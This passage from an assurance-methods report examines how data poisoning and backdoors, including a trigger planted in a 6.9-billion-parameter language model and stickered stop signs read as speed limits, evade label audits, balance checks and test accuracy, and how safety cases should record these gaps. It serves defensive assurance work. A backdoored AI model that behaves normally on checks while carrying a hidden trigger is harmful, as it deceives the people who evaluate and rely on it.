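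Some outlier methods also delete a lot of good data. SPECTRE, a defence that the designers of the label-changing attack recommend, cut attack success on trucks to about 1 per cent, but it deleted 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. On the dog data it deleted the same number and left attack success at 51.3 per cent. Deleting a fifth of a road-sign dataset could reopen coverage gaps that the developers had filled, so they would have to repeat the completeness and balance checks.

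Purpose-built filters can cover a wider range of attacks. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets of images and text, suppressed diverse attacks in tests with 19 attack configurations. The paper lists attackers who adapt to the filter and false alarms on clean data as remaining limits. Results from such a filter are far better evidence about poisoning than a data-quality score, but a developer gets them only by running the filter, which a quality clause may not require.

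### Held-out test accuracy

Many safety cases also cite the model's accuracy on held-out test data. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared how random wrong labels and backdoors affect this accuracy. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of digits and separately on 8,000 images of clothing.

Random wrong labels often lowered test accuracy. With 20 per cent of the digit labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.1 to 83.0 per cent. But the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 94.8 to 94.0 per cent, and on the clothing data it fell by just 0.2 percentage points. If a model is robust to noise, a good test result therefore doesn't rule out that a fifth of the training labels are wrong.

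Backdoors were harder to detect. With 5 per cent of the digit images poisoned, the random forest's accuracy was slightly higher than before, and the attack succeeded every time. Across all the backdoor tests, attack success was between 96.7 and 100 per cent, and accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 points. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter language model switch from English to German, its scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

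The first traffic-sign results had already shown this pattern. Gu and colleagues tried two other triggers in 2017 besides the yellow square.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
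| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages hide a drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs, which was 12 points for the bomb trigger. A buyer who asked for results by class and knew what a clean model should achieve might have become suspicious. But most buyers would not have a clean model to compare with, and a drop of a few points could have many causes. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

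Classifiers' improved accuracy has not solved the problem. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* reports results for ResNet-18, which reaches nearly 98 per cent accuracy on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. Most earlier defences let at least one of the tested attacks through, and some lowered accuracy by up to 7 points. The paper's own method, which trains on a selected subset of the data, stopped all the attacks and kept accuracy high. A developer can therefore defend a sign classifier against many known backdoors, but a reviewer can't tell from 98 per cent accuracy alone whether the developer has done so.

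### Quality results and kinds of poisoning

The last column distinguishes direct tests on poisoned data from estimates and from tests on accidental errors.

| Quality result | Poisoning it tends to reveal | Poisoning it leaves unseen | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy from inspection | Wrong labels in numbers that exceed the threshold | Clean-label poison, and wrong labels few enough to fit within the threshold | Certain for clean-label poison, since the labels are correct; estimated from counts for the rest |
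| Automatic label-error detection | Many wrong labels, though the share removed varies widely | Clean-label poison, and labels chosen to evade the audit | Direct tests, mainly on CIFAR-10 |
| Completeness and representativeness | Removal of data that leaves visible gaps | Altered values, small numbers of added examples, and poison in synthetic data | Tests on accidental errors for missing values; inferred from attack sizes for coverage |
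| Balance | Large shifts between classes of known size | Altered images with unchanged labels, and small additions to uneven classes | Estimated from published counts, with no direct test |
| Consistency and deduplication | Contradictory values and identical copies | Varied poison in the correct format | Direct for format; otherwise accidental errors and one test on a retrieval store |
| Outlier and text-quality checks | Crude or unusual poison, including some backdoors at very low rates | Poison designed to look ordinary, or poison that the chosen features do not separate | Several direct tests, with results that depend heavily on the attack |
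| Held-out test accuracy | Heavy random mislabelling, in models sensitive to it | Most backdoors, and heavy mislabelling in robust models | Strong: direct tests on digits, clothing, traffic signs and language |

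## Calculating how much a passed quality check should count

The experiments show which kinds of poison a quality check tends to miss. A reviewer still has to decide how far a passed check should change their view of the integrity claim. That depends on whether the check would probably have failed if the claim were false. If a poisoned dataset was just as likely to pass, the pass is no evidence that the data are clean, however carefully the inspectors worked.

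### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio measures how much a passed check should count as evidence that the data are clean. It is the probability of a pass if the data are clean, divided by the probability of a pass if they are poisoned. If 90 per cent of clean datasets and 30 per cent of poisoned ones would pass, the ratio is 3.

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect on the reviewer's opinion:

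odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If the reviewer starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that someone has poisoned the data, the odds in favour of clean data are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A pass with a ratio of 3 raises them to 57 to 1, so the suspicion falls to about 1.7 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds at 19 to 1, and a ratio below 1 raises the suspicion above 5 per cent.

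Two reviewers may disagree about the starting odds, or prior, which are usually a matter of judgement. They can still agree on the ratio, because it depends only on how often clean and poisoned data would pass the check.

High confidence after a check doesn't show that the check was useful. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that confidence may be high after the evidence simply because it was high before. A reviewer who starts with a 5 per cent suspicion of poisoning would still be 95 per cent confident in the data after reading a certificate with a likelihood ratio of 1.

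### Confirmation measures

Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is a method for building and assessing assurance cases. It weighs evidence using confirmation measures from philosophy, which score how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give two measures that compare a claim with its opposite. Here C is the integrity claim, not-C is its opposite, E is the passed check, and P(E given C) is the probability of a pass if the data are clean.

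- Good's measure: log [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)]
- Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure: [P(E given C) − P(E given not-C)] / [P(E given C) + P(E given not-C)]

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and has no upper or lower limit. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure ranges from −1 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 3 gives 0.48 on Good's measure, using base-10 logarithms, and 0.5 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's.

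On both, zero means that the result is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it has no bearing on the claim. The claim may still be true, and the evidence may still be useful for some other claim. A negative score means the result is evidence against the claim.

*Assurance 2.0* gives an example of apparently strong evidence that scores zero. A team wants to show that its test oracle, the means of judging whether each test outcome is correct, is sound. The team cites extensive validation of the oracle on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, and nobody knows how the changes affect the oracle, the validation has no value for the current version. A quality report that is older than the images has the same problem.

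Another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples closely resembles the quality mistake. Someone draws a card and reports that it is an ace. The report supports the claim that the card is the ace of hearts, raising its probability from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. It doesn't support the claim that the card is red, because half the aces are red and so are half of all cards. The mistake is to infer that the report supports "red" because it supports "ace of hearts" and the ace of hearts is red.

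In the same way, a good accuracy report makes it more probable that the data are "accurate and free of tampering", and data that are both must be free of tampering. But the report may support only the claim that the data are accurate. To avoid this problem, Bloomfield and Rushby require support for each part of a combined claim. They also separate a claim about something measured, such as "inspectors found at most five wrong labels in a sample of 500", from the useful claim an author wants to infer from it, and they apply the measures to the useful claim.

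### A label audit with invented figures

BSI's road-sign example has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. The other figures in this calculation are invented.

1. The reviewer wants to know whether an attacker has put 52 poisoned images into the dataset, which would be 0.1 per cent of the total.
2. Inspectors check the labels of 500 images chosen at random. If the 52 images are there, the sample misses all of them with a probability of about 0.999 to the power of 500, or 0.61. It therefore includes at least one about 39 per cent of the time.
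3. Honest labelling errors affect 0.5 per cent of the images, so the sample contains 2.5 of them on average. The audit passes if inspectors find no more than five wrong labels.
4. If the data are clean, the probability of a pass is about 0.958. This comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events.
5. If the data are poisoned, suppose that all 52 images have wrong labels and that inspectors count every one they see as an error. The average rises to 3 errors, and the probability of a pass falls to about 0.916.
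6. The likelihood ratio is 0.958/0.916, or about 1.05. The odds move from 19 to 1 to about 19.9 to 1, so a 5 per cent suspicion falls to about 4.8 per cent.

Both confirmation measures come to about 0.02, so the pass is almost worthless as evidence of integrity. The inspectors would have a 39 per cent chance of looking at a poisoned image, but the rule lets the dataset pass even if they find a few wrong labels.

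A failed audit would be more informative than a passed one. The probability of failure is about 0.042 with clean data and 0.084 with poisoned data, so a failure would raise the estimated probability of poisoning from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. A developer who corrects the labels and repeats the audit without asking where the errors came from discards this evidence.

If the poison is clean-label, the 52 images have correct labels and add nothing to the error count, so the probability of a pass is 0.958 whether or not the dataset is poisoned. The ratio is therefore 1, both measures are zero, and the suspicion stays at 5 per cent.

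The balance check does little better. An average class has about 1,200 images, so 52 more would add 4.3 per cent. If images of a sign turn up at random, the number collected would typically vary by about 35 from one collection to the next, so an excess of 52 is not unusual. A requirement that each class stay within 10 per cent of 1,200 would accept 1,252. If the developers instead trim every class to the same size, as in BSI's example, the final counts are the same with or without the attacker, so the ratio for a pass is exactly 1.

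Citing several such results together doesn't help much. The ratios of independent results multiply, so three checks with a ratio of 1 each have a combined ratio of 1. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for further evidence that would be surprising, given what the reviewer already knows, if the claim were false. Few people would be surprised if a second label audit under the same rule also passed.

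### Tolerances and audit sizes

The developer chose a tolerance of 1 per cent, or five errors in 500, so that data with ordinary labelling errors would usually pass. Across the whole dataset, 1 per cent is 520 wrong labels. Ordinary errors account for about 260 of these, so the attacker could add another 260 without exceeding the tolerance. That is 0.5 per cent of the images, the same share that was poisoned in the traffic-sign attack described earlier. If the attacker added all 260, the audit would still pass about 62 per cent of the time.

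Like the 0.99 threshold in the earlier example, the tolerance limits the number of errors but not their cause. Better labelling can even give an attacker more room. If honest errors fell to 0.1 per cent and the developer left the tolerance unchanged, 468 poisoned images would fit within it.

The table shows how much a larger audit would help by comparing two audit sizes under two rules. In the last two rows, a single suspicious error, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, fails the audit. These rows assume that inspectors recognise every poisoned image they see as suspicious and never mistake an honest error for a suspicious one.

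| Audit and rule for a pass | Pass if clean | Pass with 52 wrong-label images | Likelihood ratio | A 5% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, up to 5 wrong labels | 0.958 | 0.916 | 1.05 | 4.8% |
| 3,000 images, up to 30 wrong labels | 0.9998 | 0.997 | 1.003 | 5.0% |
| 500 images, no suspicious errors | 1 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 3.1% |
| 3,000 images, no suspicious errors | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.3% |

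Under the 1 per cent rule, the larger audit is worse evidence about poisoning. It estimates the error rate more precisely, and that rate is below 1 per cent with or without the attacker, so poisoned and clean datasets both almost always pass. The extra auditing helps only if the developer also changes the rule.

A rule that allows no errors of any kind would give the same ratios as the last two rows, but it isn't practical. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 honest errors on average, so clean data would pass only about three times in ten million. The developer has to correct the honest errors first or apply the rule only to suspicious errors.

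The inspectors need a sample of roughly 3 divided by the poisoned share to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one poisoned image. That means 3,000 images for a share of 0.1 per cent and about 30,000 for 0.01 per cent, at which point they might as well check the whole dataset. Against clean-label poison, the ratio is 1 in every row of the table, and no label audit of any size can improve on it. Inspectors who also looked for odd stickers would be doing a different check, with its own ratio.

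### An adversary who knows the check

The calculation so far has treated the attack as fixed. A reviewer who doesn't know which attack to expect might average over several. Suppose that 90 per cent of attackers mislabel 3 per cent of the images and the other 10 per cent use clean-label poison. The audit of 500 images would catch nearly all of the first group, so a poisoned dataset would pass only about 10 per cent of the time overall. The ratio would be about 10, and a pass would cut the suspicion from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

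This figure is reliable only if attackers ignore the audit when choosing their methods. Once they learn that inspectors check labels, those who can use clean-label poison have a strong reason to use it, and the ratio goes back to 1. Averaging detection rates over the reviewer's list of attacks is misleading because an attacker needs only one that works. A cautious reviewer should therefore calculate the ratio for each attack that a capable adversary could carry out and use the lowest.

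The list should include only attacks that would still do harm. A check can count for a lot if evading it ruins the attack, as with the similar-images check and the mislabelled trucks. It is sensible to assume that every attacker knows about a published clause, but too pessimistic to assume that every attacker knows every check.

Past cases can also mislead. The poisoned datasets that a developer knows about are the ones that someone caught, so a detection rate calculated from them will probably be too high. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a wartime example of the same problem, in which analysts counted bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The fuselage had more holes per square foot than the engines. Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, since aircraft hit there had not come back.

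Methods designed for random failures can have the same difficulty. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), by Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, gives the example of a stop-sign recogniser whose probability of missing a sign without a warning must be below 0.002. The recogniser can meet this target with 99.99 per cent statistical confidence by missing fewer than 149 signs in a test on 100,000 representative images. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues also allow for use outside the intended setting, for instance when a car crosses from Germany into France. Nobody can test every such situation, so they assume that the recogniser always fails there. If it is used outside the intended setting 0.05 per cent of the time, the permitted failure rate in the test falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015.

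The worst-case assumption could be extended to a backdoor by treating every sign with the trigger as a certain failure. We would still need to estimate how often the trigger will appear, which is much harder. Records of past journeys can show how often cars leave Germany, but not how many yellow notes someone will stick on signs next year, or at which junctions.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

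Some researchers calculate confidence in an entire safety case. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 ways of doing this and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results.

One example uses an argument about 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, the technique gave the top claim a sufficiency score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.765. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its hazard controls, the score dropped to 0.079. A data section with 20 good data-quality reports and one unsupported integrity claim could likewise produce a reassuring score despite that gap.

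With another technique, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has a trustworthy source of figures for how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, so the techniques rely on expert judgement of unknown accuracy. Readers may then trust the result too much because it looks precise. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system until there is strong, direct evidence that the techniques work.

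Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of the implausible results come from calculating confidence in unsound arguments. Under their method, reviewers check the logic and resolve the defeaters before calculating confidence. A claim with almost no support would fail that first step, so 20 strong claims could not hide it. They also multiply the result by confidence in the hazard list instead of averaging it in, so serious doubt about the list greatly lowers the result.

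They agree that numbers can do harm. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the risk. But words can also mislead people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

The reply deals fairly well with the hidden weak claim, provided that someone has written the claim down. If the author leaves out the integrity claim, reviewers may judge the argument sound and calculate confidence in a case that never mentions tampering. The reply deals less well with the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the figures are subjective judgements and want assessors to reach them by consensus, but a group can agree on a number that none of them has good grounds for.

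Even with agreed inputs, an overall figure may be hard to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied two earlier Assurance 2.0 calculations to a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in the fragment's main claim required 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven parts. If one of seven such parts were the integrity claim, at the 95.2 per cent left by the first label audit, and the other six stayed at 99.3 per cent, multiplying them would give about 91 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use because the results are so conservative. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce credible numbers, but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case by exposing doubts.

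These criticisms apply less to the label-audit calculation because it covers one check and doesn't combine scores from across a safety case. Its two pass probabilities follow from the sample size, the rule and the error rates, so another reviewer can reproduce them. The 5 per cent prior and the 52 images are much weaker inputs, but the result for clean-label poison depends on neither. The 0.3 per cent in the last row of the table is far less secure because it depends on the prior, the size of the attack and how reliably the inspectors spot poisoned images.

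### When a qualitative judgement is enough

In most cases *Assurance 2.0* doesn't call for numbers, and recommends thinking about the same probabilities as low, medium or high. For a quality certificate, it is often enough to ask how surprised an expert would be by a pass if the data were clean, and how surprised if a competent attacker had poisoned them. If the expert would expect a pass in both cases, the certificate is little or no evidence of integrity, and calculating the ratio precisely would add nothing.

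When the answers differ, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale from certain to very surprised, with a representative number for each answer, such as 0.9 for "confident" and 0.1 for "surprised". An expert who would be confident of a pass with clean data and surprised by one with poisoned data has in effect given a ratio of 9. This number is rough, but it is enough to tell whether a check is useful.

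Exact figures are worth calculating when the developer has to choose a sample size or a pass rule, because intuition is poor here. Few people would guess, for example, that checking six times as many labels could weaken the evidence. Exact figures also help the developer choose between two checks that cost different amounts when the budget covers only one.

Whoever reports these figures to the person approving the system should also state the attack on which they are based. "The audit had a 95 per cent chance of finding 52 mislabelled images and no chance of finding correctly labelled ones" is more useful than "we are 99.7 per cent confident that the data are clean", even though both could come from the same row of the table.

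## Recording the gap in the confidence argument

Once a reviewer has worked out which attacks a label audit would find and how often, someone has to record the results in the safety case. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose dividing the safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument explains how the developers have controlled each hazard. The confidence argument, where these results belong, justifies trust in the safety argument's evidence and reasoning, and records the limits of that trust.

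### Why separate the two arguments

According to Hawkins and colleagues, authors often put anything that might bear on safety into the argument. For a road-sign detector, that could mean the labellers' training records, the settings of the annotation software and every certificate the supplier holds. The argument grows until readers can't follow it, and authors leave out steps that matter because nobody notices the omission in so much text.

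Under the proposed rule, every goal in the safety argument must be a claim about the system or its parts and must play a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. For example, "The detector recognises stop signs in fog" qualifies, but "The inspectors received training" belongs in the confidence argument, as a reason to trust the inspectors' report. Documents can appear in the safety argument only as evidence or context.

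A certificate of conformity is a document, so under this rule an author can't use "the data conform to ISO/IEC 5259-2" as a goal. The author has to state the claim about the detector that the certificate is meant to support, and explain in the confidence argument why it does. This makes it harder to use the certificate as evidence that nobody has poisoned the data.

The US Food and Drug Administration also recommends a separate confidence argument in submissions, according to *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* (Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, 2015).

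### Assurance claim points

An assurance claim point (ACP) connects the two arguments. It is a small black square on the GSN diagram, with a name such as ACP1, and it marks an assertion that the confidence argument must justify. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

- On an inference, the author asserts that the lower goals are enough to establish the higher one.
- On a context, the author asserts that some background information, such as a list of hazards, is right for this argument.
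- On a piece of evidence, the author asserts that the document is enough to support the goal above it.

The *GSN Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club Assurance Case Working Group, 2021), which defines GSN, has since adopted these points and added rules for placing them. The square goes on a document's symbol if the doubt is whether the document is trustworthy, and on the link between the document and the claim if the doubt is whether the document suits the claim. An inference from several goals gets one square for the whole step, because the goals support the higher claim together. The matching part of the confidence argument can be a paragraph of ordinary text, a goal in the same diagram or a separate module.

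### From a marked point to a justified deficit

The method has five steps.

1. Mark the point. In a large safety case it may not be practical to cover every link, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest giving priority to those that support the most significant reductions in risk.

2. Ask whether the evidence or context is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate to the claim. A label audit is trustworthy if the inspectors followed the procedure and looked at the right version of the images. It is appropriate if its result bears on the claim above it. For an inference, the question is whether the lower goals are enough.

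3. List the assurance deficits. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim. If nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, for example, the author should ask how likely such an analysis would be to find one. For training images, the author can ask what a thorough search for tampering would be likely to find.

4. Reduce the deficits that can be reduced. The effort should be in proportion to the risk.

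5. Justify the deficits that remain. The author has to show that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument would hold up reasonably well if the claim were wrong.

The second step is especially useful against the quality mistake, because a fully trustworthy audit can still be the wrong evidence. Hawkins and colleagues note that trustworthiness is usually easier to argue than appropriateness, and they require an argument for each so that authors don't neglect appropriateness. They also compare trustworthiness to the legal concept of integrity of evidence. This is another meaning of "integrity", and a label report can have it even if many of the images are poisoned.

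For the fourth step they list four kinds of change. The last column applies each to a possible backdoor in the road-sign detector.

| What changes | Example from Hawkins and colleagues | For the road-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Add a hardware backup when nobody can show that the software is safe enough | Make the car also brake for stop signs on a surveyed map |
| System operation | Limit the conditions of use | Use the system only on roads that the map covers |
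| Safety argument | Add an independent source of evidence | Add a goal about tampering, with its own evidence |
| Evidence in the confidence argument | Test more of the software's functions | Check every label instead of a sample |

The fifth step needs care when the doubt concerns an attacker. The 2011 paper's main example is an insulin pump, and one deficit is that patients might alter the pump so that it no longer matches its design document. The paper accepts this deficit because patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm.

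The second reason is much better than the first. People who poison data try to avoid discovery, so a lack of reports may only mean that nobody has looked. But the method requires only one of the two reasons, so an author could accept a poisoning deficit just because no one had reported any poisoning. A reviewer should ask what would happen to the car if the images were poisoned. This doesn't require guessing how many attackers there are, but the reviewer still has to check that the same attacker couldn't defeat the backup.

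### Three deficits in the road-sign detector

The fragment below is invented. It applies the four types of requirement in the AMLAS pattern to BSI's road-sign detector and assumes that the developers bought the 52,000 photographs from a picture agency. The hazard, H1, is that the car enters a junction without stopping at a stop sign.

- Goal 1: The training data do not cause the detector to miss or misread a stop sign.
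  - Context: The dataset description, which names the agency. ACP2 is on this symbol.
  - Strategy: Argue over relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. ACP1 is on the arrow from Goal 1 to this strategy.
    - Goal 2: Irrelevant images do not cause such errors.
    - Goal 3: Gaps in coverage do not cause such errors.
    - Goal 4: Wrong labels do not cause such errors. Evidence: an audit of 500 labels, which passes with up to five wrong. ACP3 is on the arrow from Goal 4 to the audit.
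    - Goal 5: Imbalance between kinds of sign does not cause such errors.

#### ACP1: the four requirement types may not suffice

- Deficit: The developers have not shown that relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance cover every way in which the data could cause H1. A correctly labelled photograph that an attacker has prepared can meet all four types of requirement.
- Effect on H1: The detector could learn to read any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit, and the car would drive into the junction.
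- Decision: Close the deficit. The author adds Goal 6, that nobody has deliberately shaped the training data, at source or later, to change the detector's behaviour. Goal 6 stays marked as undeveloped until the security lead supplies evidence for it, which has to happen before road trials.

The developers have not looked for tampering, so they can't justify leaving this deficit open by saying that tampering is unlikely. A backup such as a map might keep the car out of the junction, but it would not make Goal 1 true. Adding Goal 6 states the missing claim and shows readers that nobody has supported it yet, but it does not close the deficit by itself.

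#### ACP2: the developers take the data's origin on trust

- Deficit: The dataset description names the agency, and the developers have not checked anything further. They do not know who took each photograph or who could have changed the files before delivery.
- Effect on H1: A contributor could have uploaded photographs that plant the same backdoor.
- Reduction: The agency supplies a record of contributors and a checksum for each file. The car also brakes for any stop sign on a surveyed map, which another company compiles from its own images. On unmapped roads and at roadworks, the system hands control to the driver.
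- Reason for leaving the rest: The records cannot reveal what a contributor intended. With the map in place, a misread sign leads to H1 only if the map lacks that sign too, which should mean only signs put up since the last monthly update. The head of safety accepts this for the first release, and will review it if the agency, the map or the update interval changes.

An attacker could still find a new sign and put a sticker on it, so the monthly update is an important part of the reason for leaving the deficit. If the company switched to yearly updates, the entry would no longer justify doing so.

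#### ACP3: the label audit was not designed to find tampering

- Deficit: The audit estimates how many labels are wrong. It does not test whether the wrong labels are concentrated on stop signs, and nobody asked the inspectors to report what the errors had in common.
- Effect on H1: Suppose that honest mistakes already affect 0.5 per cent of the labels, or about 260 images. If an attacker added another 260 stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits, about 1 per cent of all labels would be wrong. The audit would still pass about 62 per cent of the time, and the detector could learn the backdoor from the attacker's images.
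- Decision: Close the deficit. The data team checks every image for stop signs with another label and investigates any it finds before correcting them.

The decision depends on the effort required. At five seconds per image, one person could check all 52,000 images in about 72 hours, which is very little work for a hazard that could kill someone. The full check would still miss clean-label poison, so the author should not cite it as the evidence for Goal 6.

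### Two bad entries and their repair

The first bad entry is "Security is out of scope." A limit on scope can be legitimate, but this one doesn't identify who covers security, if anyone does. The safety team may believe that the security team has analysed the training images when it has not.

The AMLAS guidance has a better model. Hawkins and colleagues leave the correctness of the system's safety requirements outside the machine-learning argument. They state this as an assumption, and add that the safety case for the whole system should contain the full argument and evidence for it. An author who prefers to leave tampering to the security team, instead of adding Goal 6, could write:

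- Repaired entry: This argument assumes that nobody has tampered with the training images. Goal S4 of the car's security case makes that claim, covering the images at source and later. The security lead has agreed to support S4 and will supply the evidence before road trials. Until then, Goal 1 holds only for data that nobody has tampered with.

GSN has a symbol for such a reference, the away goal, which repeats the exact wording of a claim from another part of the case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that an author who uses one also asserts that the two claims have compatible contexts. For instance, support that covers Monday to Friday is not enough for a claim about all seven days. If S4 covers the images only from the day they reached the developer, it does not support a claim that includes the picture agency.

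The second bad entry is "Residual risk from the reused weights is low." It refers to the truck network's weights in BSI's example, but it includes no supporting reason or definition of "low."

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) suggests grading each remaining doubt as significant, minor or negligible. A significant doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern, so the developers have to eliminate or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. For example, ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even in combination. Expert reviewers set the threshold and record it.

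- Repaired entry: The starting weights came from an autonomous truck, and the developers have not seen the images behind them. A backdoor in those weights could survive retraining and lead to H1. The surveyed map leaves only newly erected signs exposed, so the doubt is minor. The head of safety accepts it for the first release, and the team will train the next version without the truck's weights.

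A reviewer can now disagree with something specific, such as whether a backdoor that affects every new stop sign is really minor. The repair also shows that this entry and the one at ACP2 rely on the same map. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a weakness. The map should have its own assurance claim point, because an error in it would undermine both entries.

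### The objection that separation hides the gap

The safety argument shows only a black square at ACP3, so readers have to turn to the confidence argument to learn what is wrong with the audit. The square looks the same whether the confidence argument is complete or contains a serious open deficit. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński object that assurance claim points make it harder to give a reader a combined view of both arguments. An official who receives only the main diagram and a summary is the most likely to miss the deficit.

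As a compromise, they expand the justification that an author gives for each step of the main argument into a small confidence argument, with the justification at the top. Software can show or hide this smaller argument. They tried this on a published infusion pump safety case with more than 600 elements, and a review found 127 reasons for doubt. Searching freely was more efficient than using a checklist of five general types of doubt. The safety case was an unfinished research draft, so 127 may not be typical. In some places they resolved the doubt by correcting the main argument and needed no confidence argument.

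Assurance 2.0 goes further by putting the doubt inside the argument. A reviewer attaches a defeater, a recorded reason for doubt, to a step or claim. The affected claim then counts as unsupported. Barrett and colleagues explain that every claim above it does too, up to the top. A defeater at ACP1 reading "correctly labelled images could still be poisoned" would leave the whole case for the car unsupported until someone dealt with it, so the gap would be hard to overlook.

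Bloomfield and Rushby also object to the kind of inference that ACP1 marks. If the lower goals only suggest that the higher one is true, they argue, the step is either fallacious or missing a goal, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. They would have the author add a side-claim that the lower goals are enough. For the detector, this would be "Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance cover every way in which the training data could cause H1." This side-claim needs support like any other goal, and an author who tries to support it will soon discover that it is false.

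Under Assurance 2.0, an author can still hide a gap by accepting it too easily. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) summarises the method as requiring an author to accept any unresolved defeaters before the case is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to make these decisions consciously and record them in the case, but they ignore the accepted doubts when they assess whether the argument is sound. If a manager wrongly accepts the poisoning doubt as negligible, the top claim counts as supported again. The doubt remains on record, but a reader who looks only at the verdict will miss it.

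Separation works better for people who need detail. An engineer can follow how the car controls H1 without reading about inspectors' training, and a data specialist can go through the claim points one at a time. Stating doubts within the argument works better for whoever approves the system, because an unresolved doubt changes the status of the claim they rely on. Including the doubts makes the diagram larger, although software can hide the parts a reader doesn't need.

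A project can use both. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group allows authors to leave challenges visible in a finished GSN argument, where they may represent accepted doubts. For the detector, the deficit at ACP1 belongs in the main argument because it could make Goal 1 false even if Goals 2 to 5 are true. The details of the label audit can stay in the confidence argument as long as nobody uses the audit to support Goal 6.

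The choice of notation probably matters less than when people start looking for deficits. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) argues that better processes would improve safety cases more than new notations or tools. To counter confirmation bias and safety cases written after the fact, his method has developers look for ways the system may not be safe. If the team looks for deficits before it buys the photographs, it can still choose another supplier or ask for contributor records. After training, it may have to choose between an expensive retraining and finding a convenient reason to accept the risk.

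## Writing the assumptions and defeaters about adversarial data

The confidence argument for the road-sign detector leaves Goal 6, the claim that nobody has tampered with the images, without evidence. Nobody on the team has seen the images used to train the truck network, either. An author can state limits like these as assumptions, scope exclusions or defeaters (recorded reasons for doubt), and the choice affects whether the safety case looks finished.

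### Choosing the form

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for working out the status of each claim in a case. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, but an assumption counts as true. Suppose the developers have no evidence for the claim "Nobody has tampered with the training images." Whoever writes the case can finish it by relabelling this claim as an assumption, without learning anything about the images. Bloomfield and colleagues want a justification for every assumption, but people have to judge it, because the automatic check covers only whether the parts of the argument fit together.

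| Form | What the author states | When it is honest | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The argument takes this as true | Someone owns it, there is a reason to believe it, and someone would notice if it failed | Count as supported |
| Exclusion | Another document covers this | The entry names the document and the claim in it, and that claim really covers the matter | Hold only within the stated scope |
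| Defeater | This may be wrong | The author answers it or leaves it visibly open | Unsupported until someone answers it or accepts the risk |

An honest assumption needs a way to notice that it has failed, and with poisoning this is the hard part. The data lead could own the assumption "The picture agency's contributors are honest" and offer a reason for it, such as that few contributors would have a motive to harm the car. But a backdoored detector reads ordinary signs correctly, so the data lead would have no way to notice that one contributor was dishonest, and the statement should be a defeater instead.

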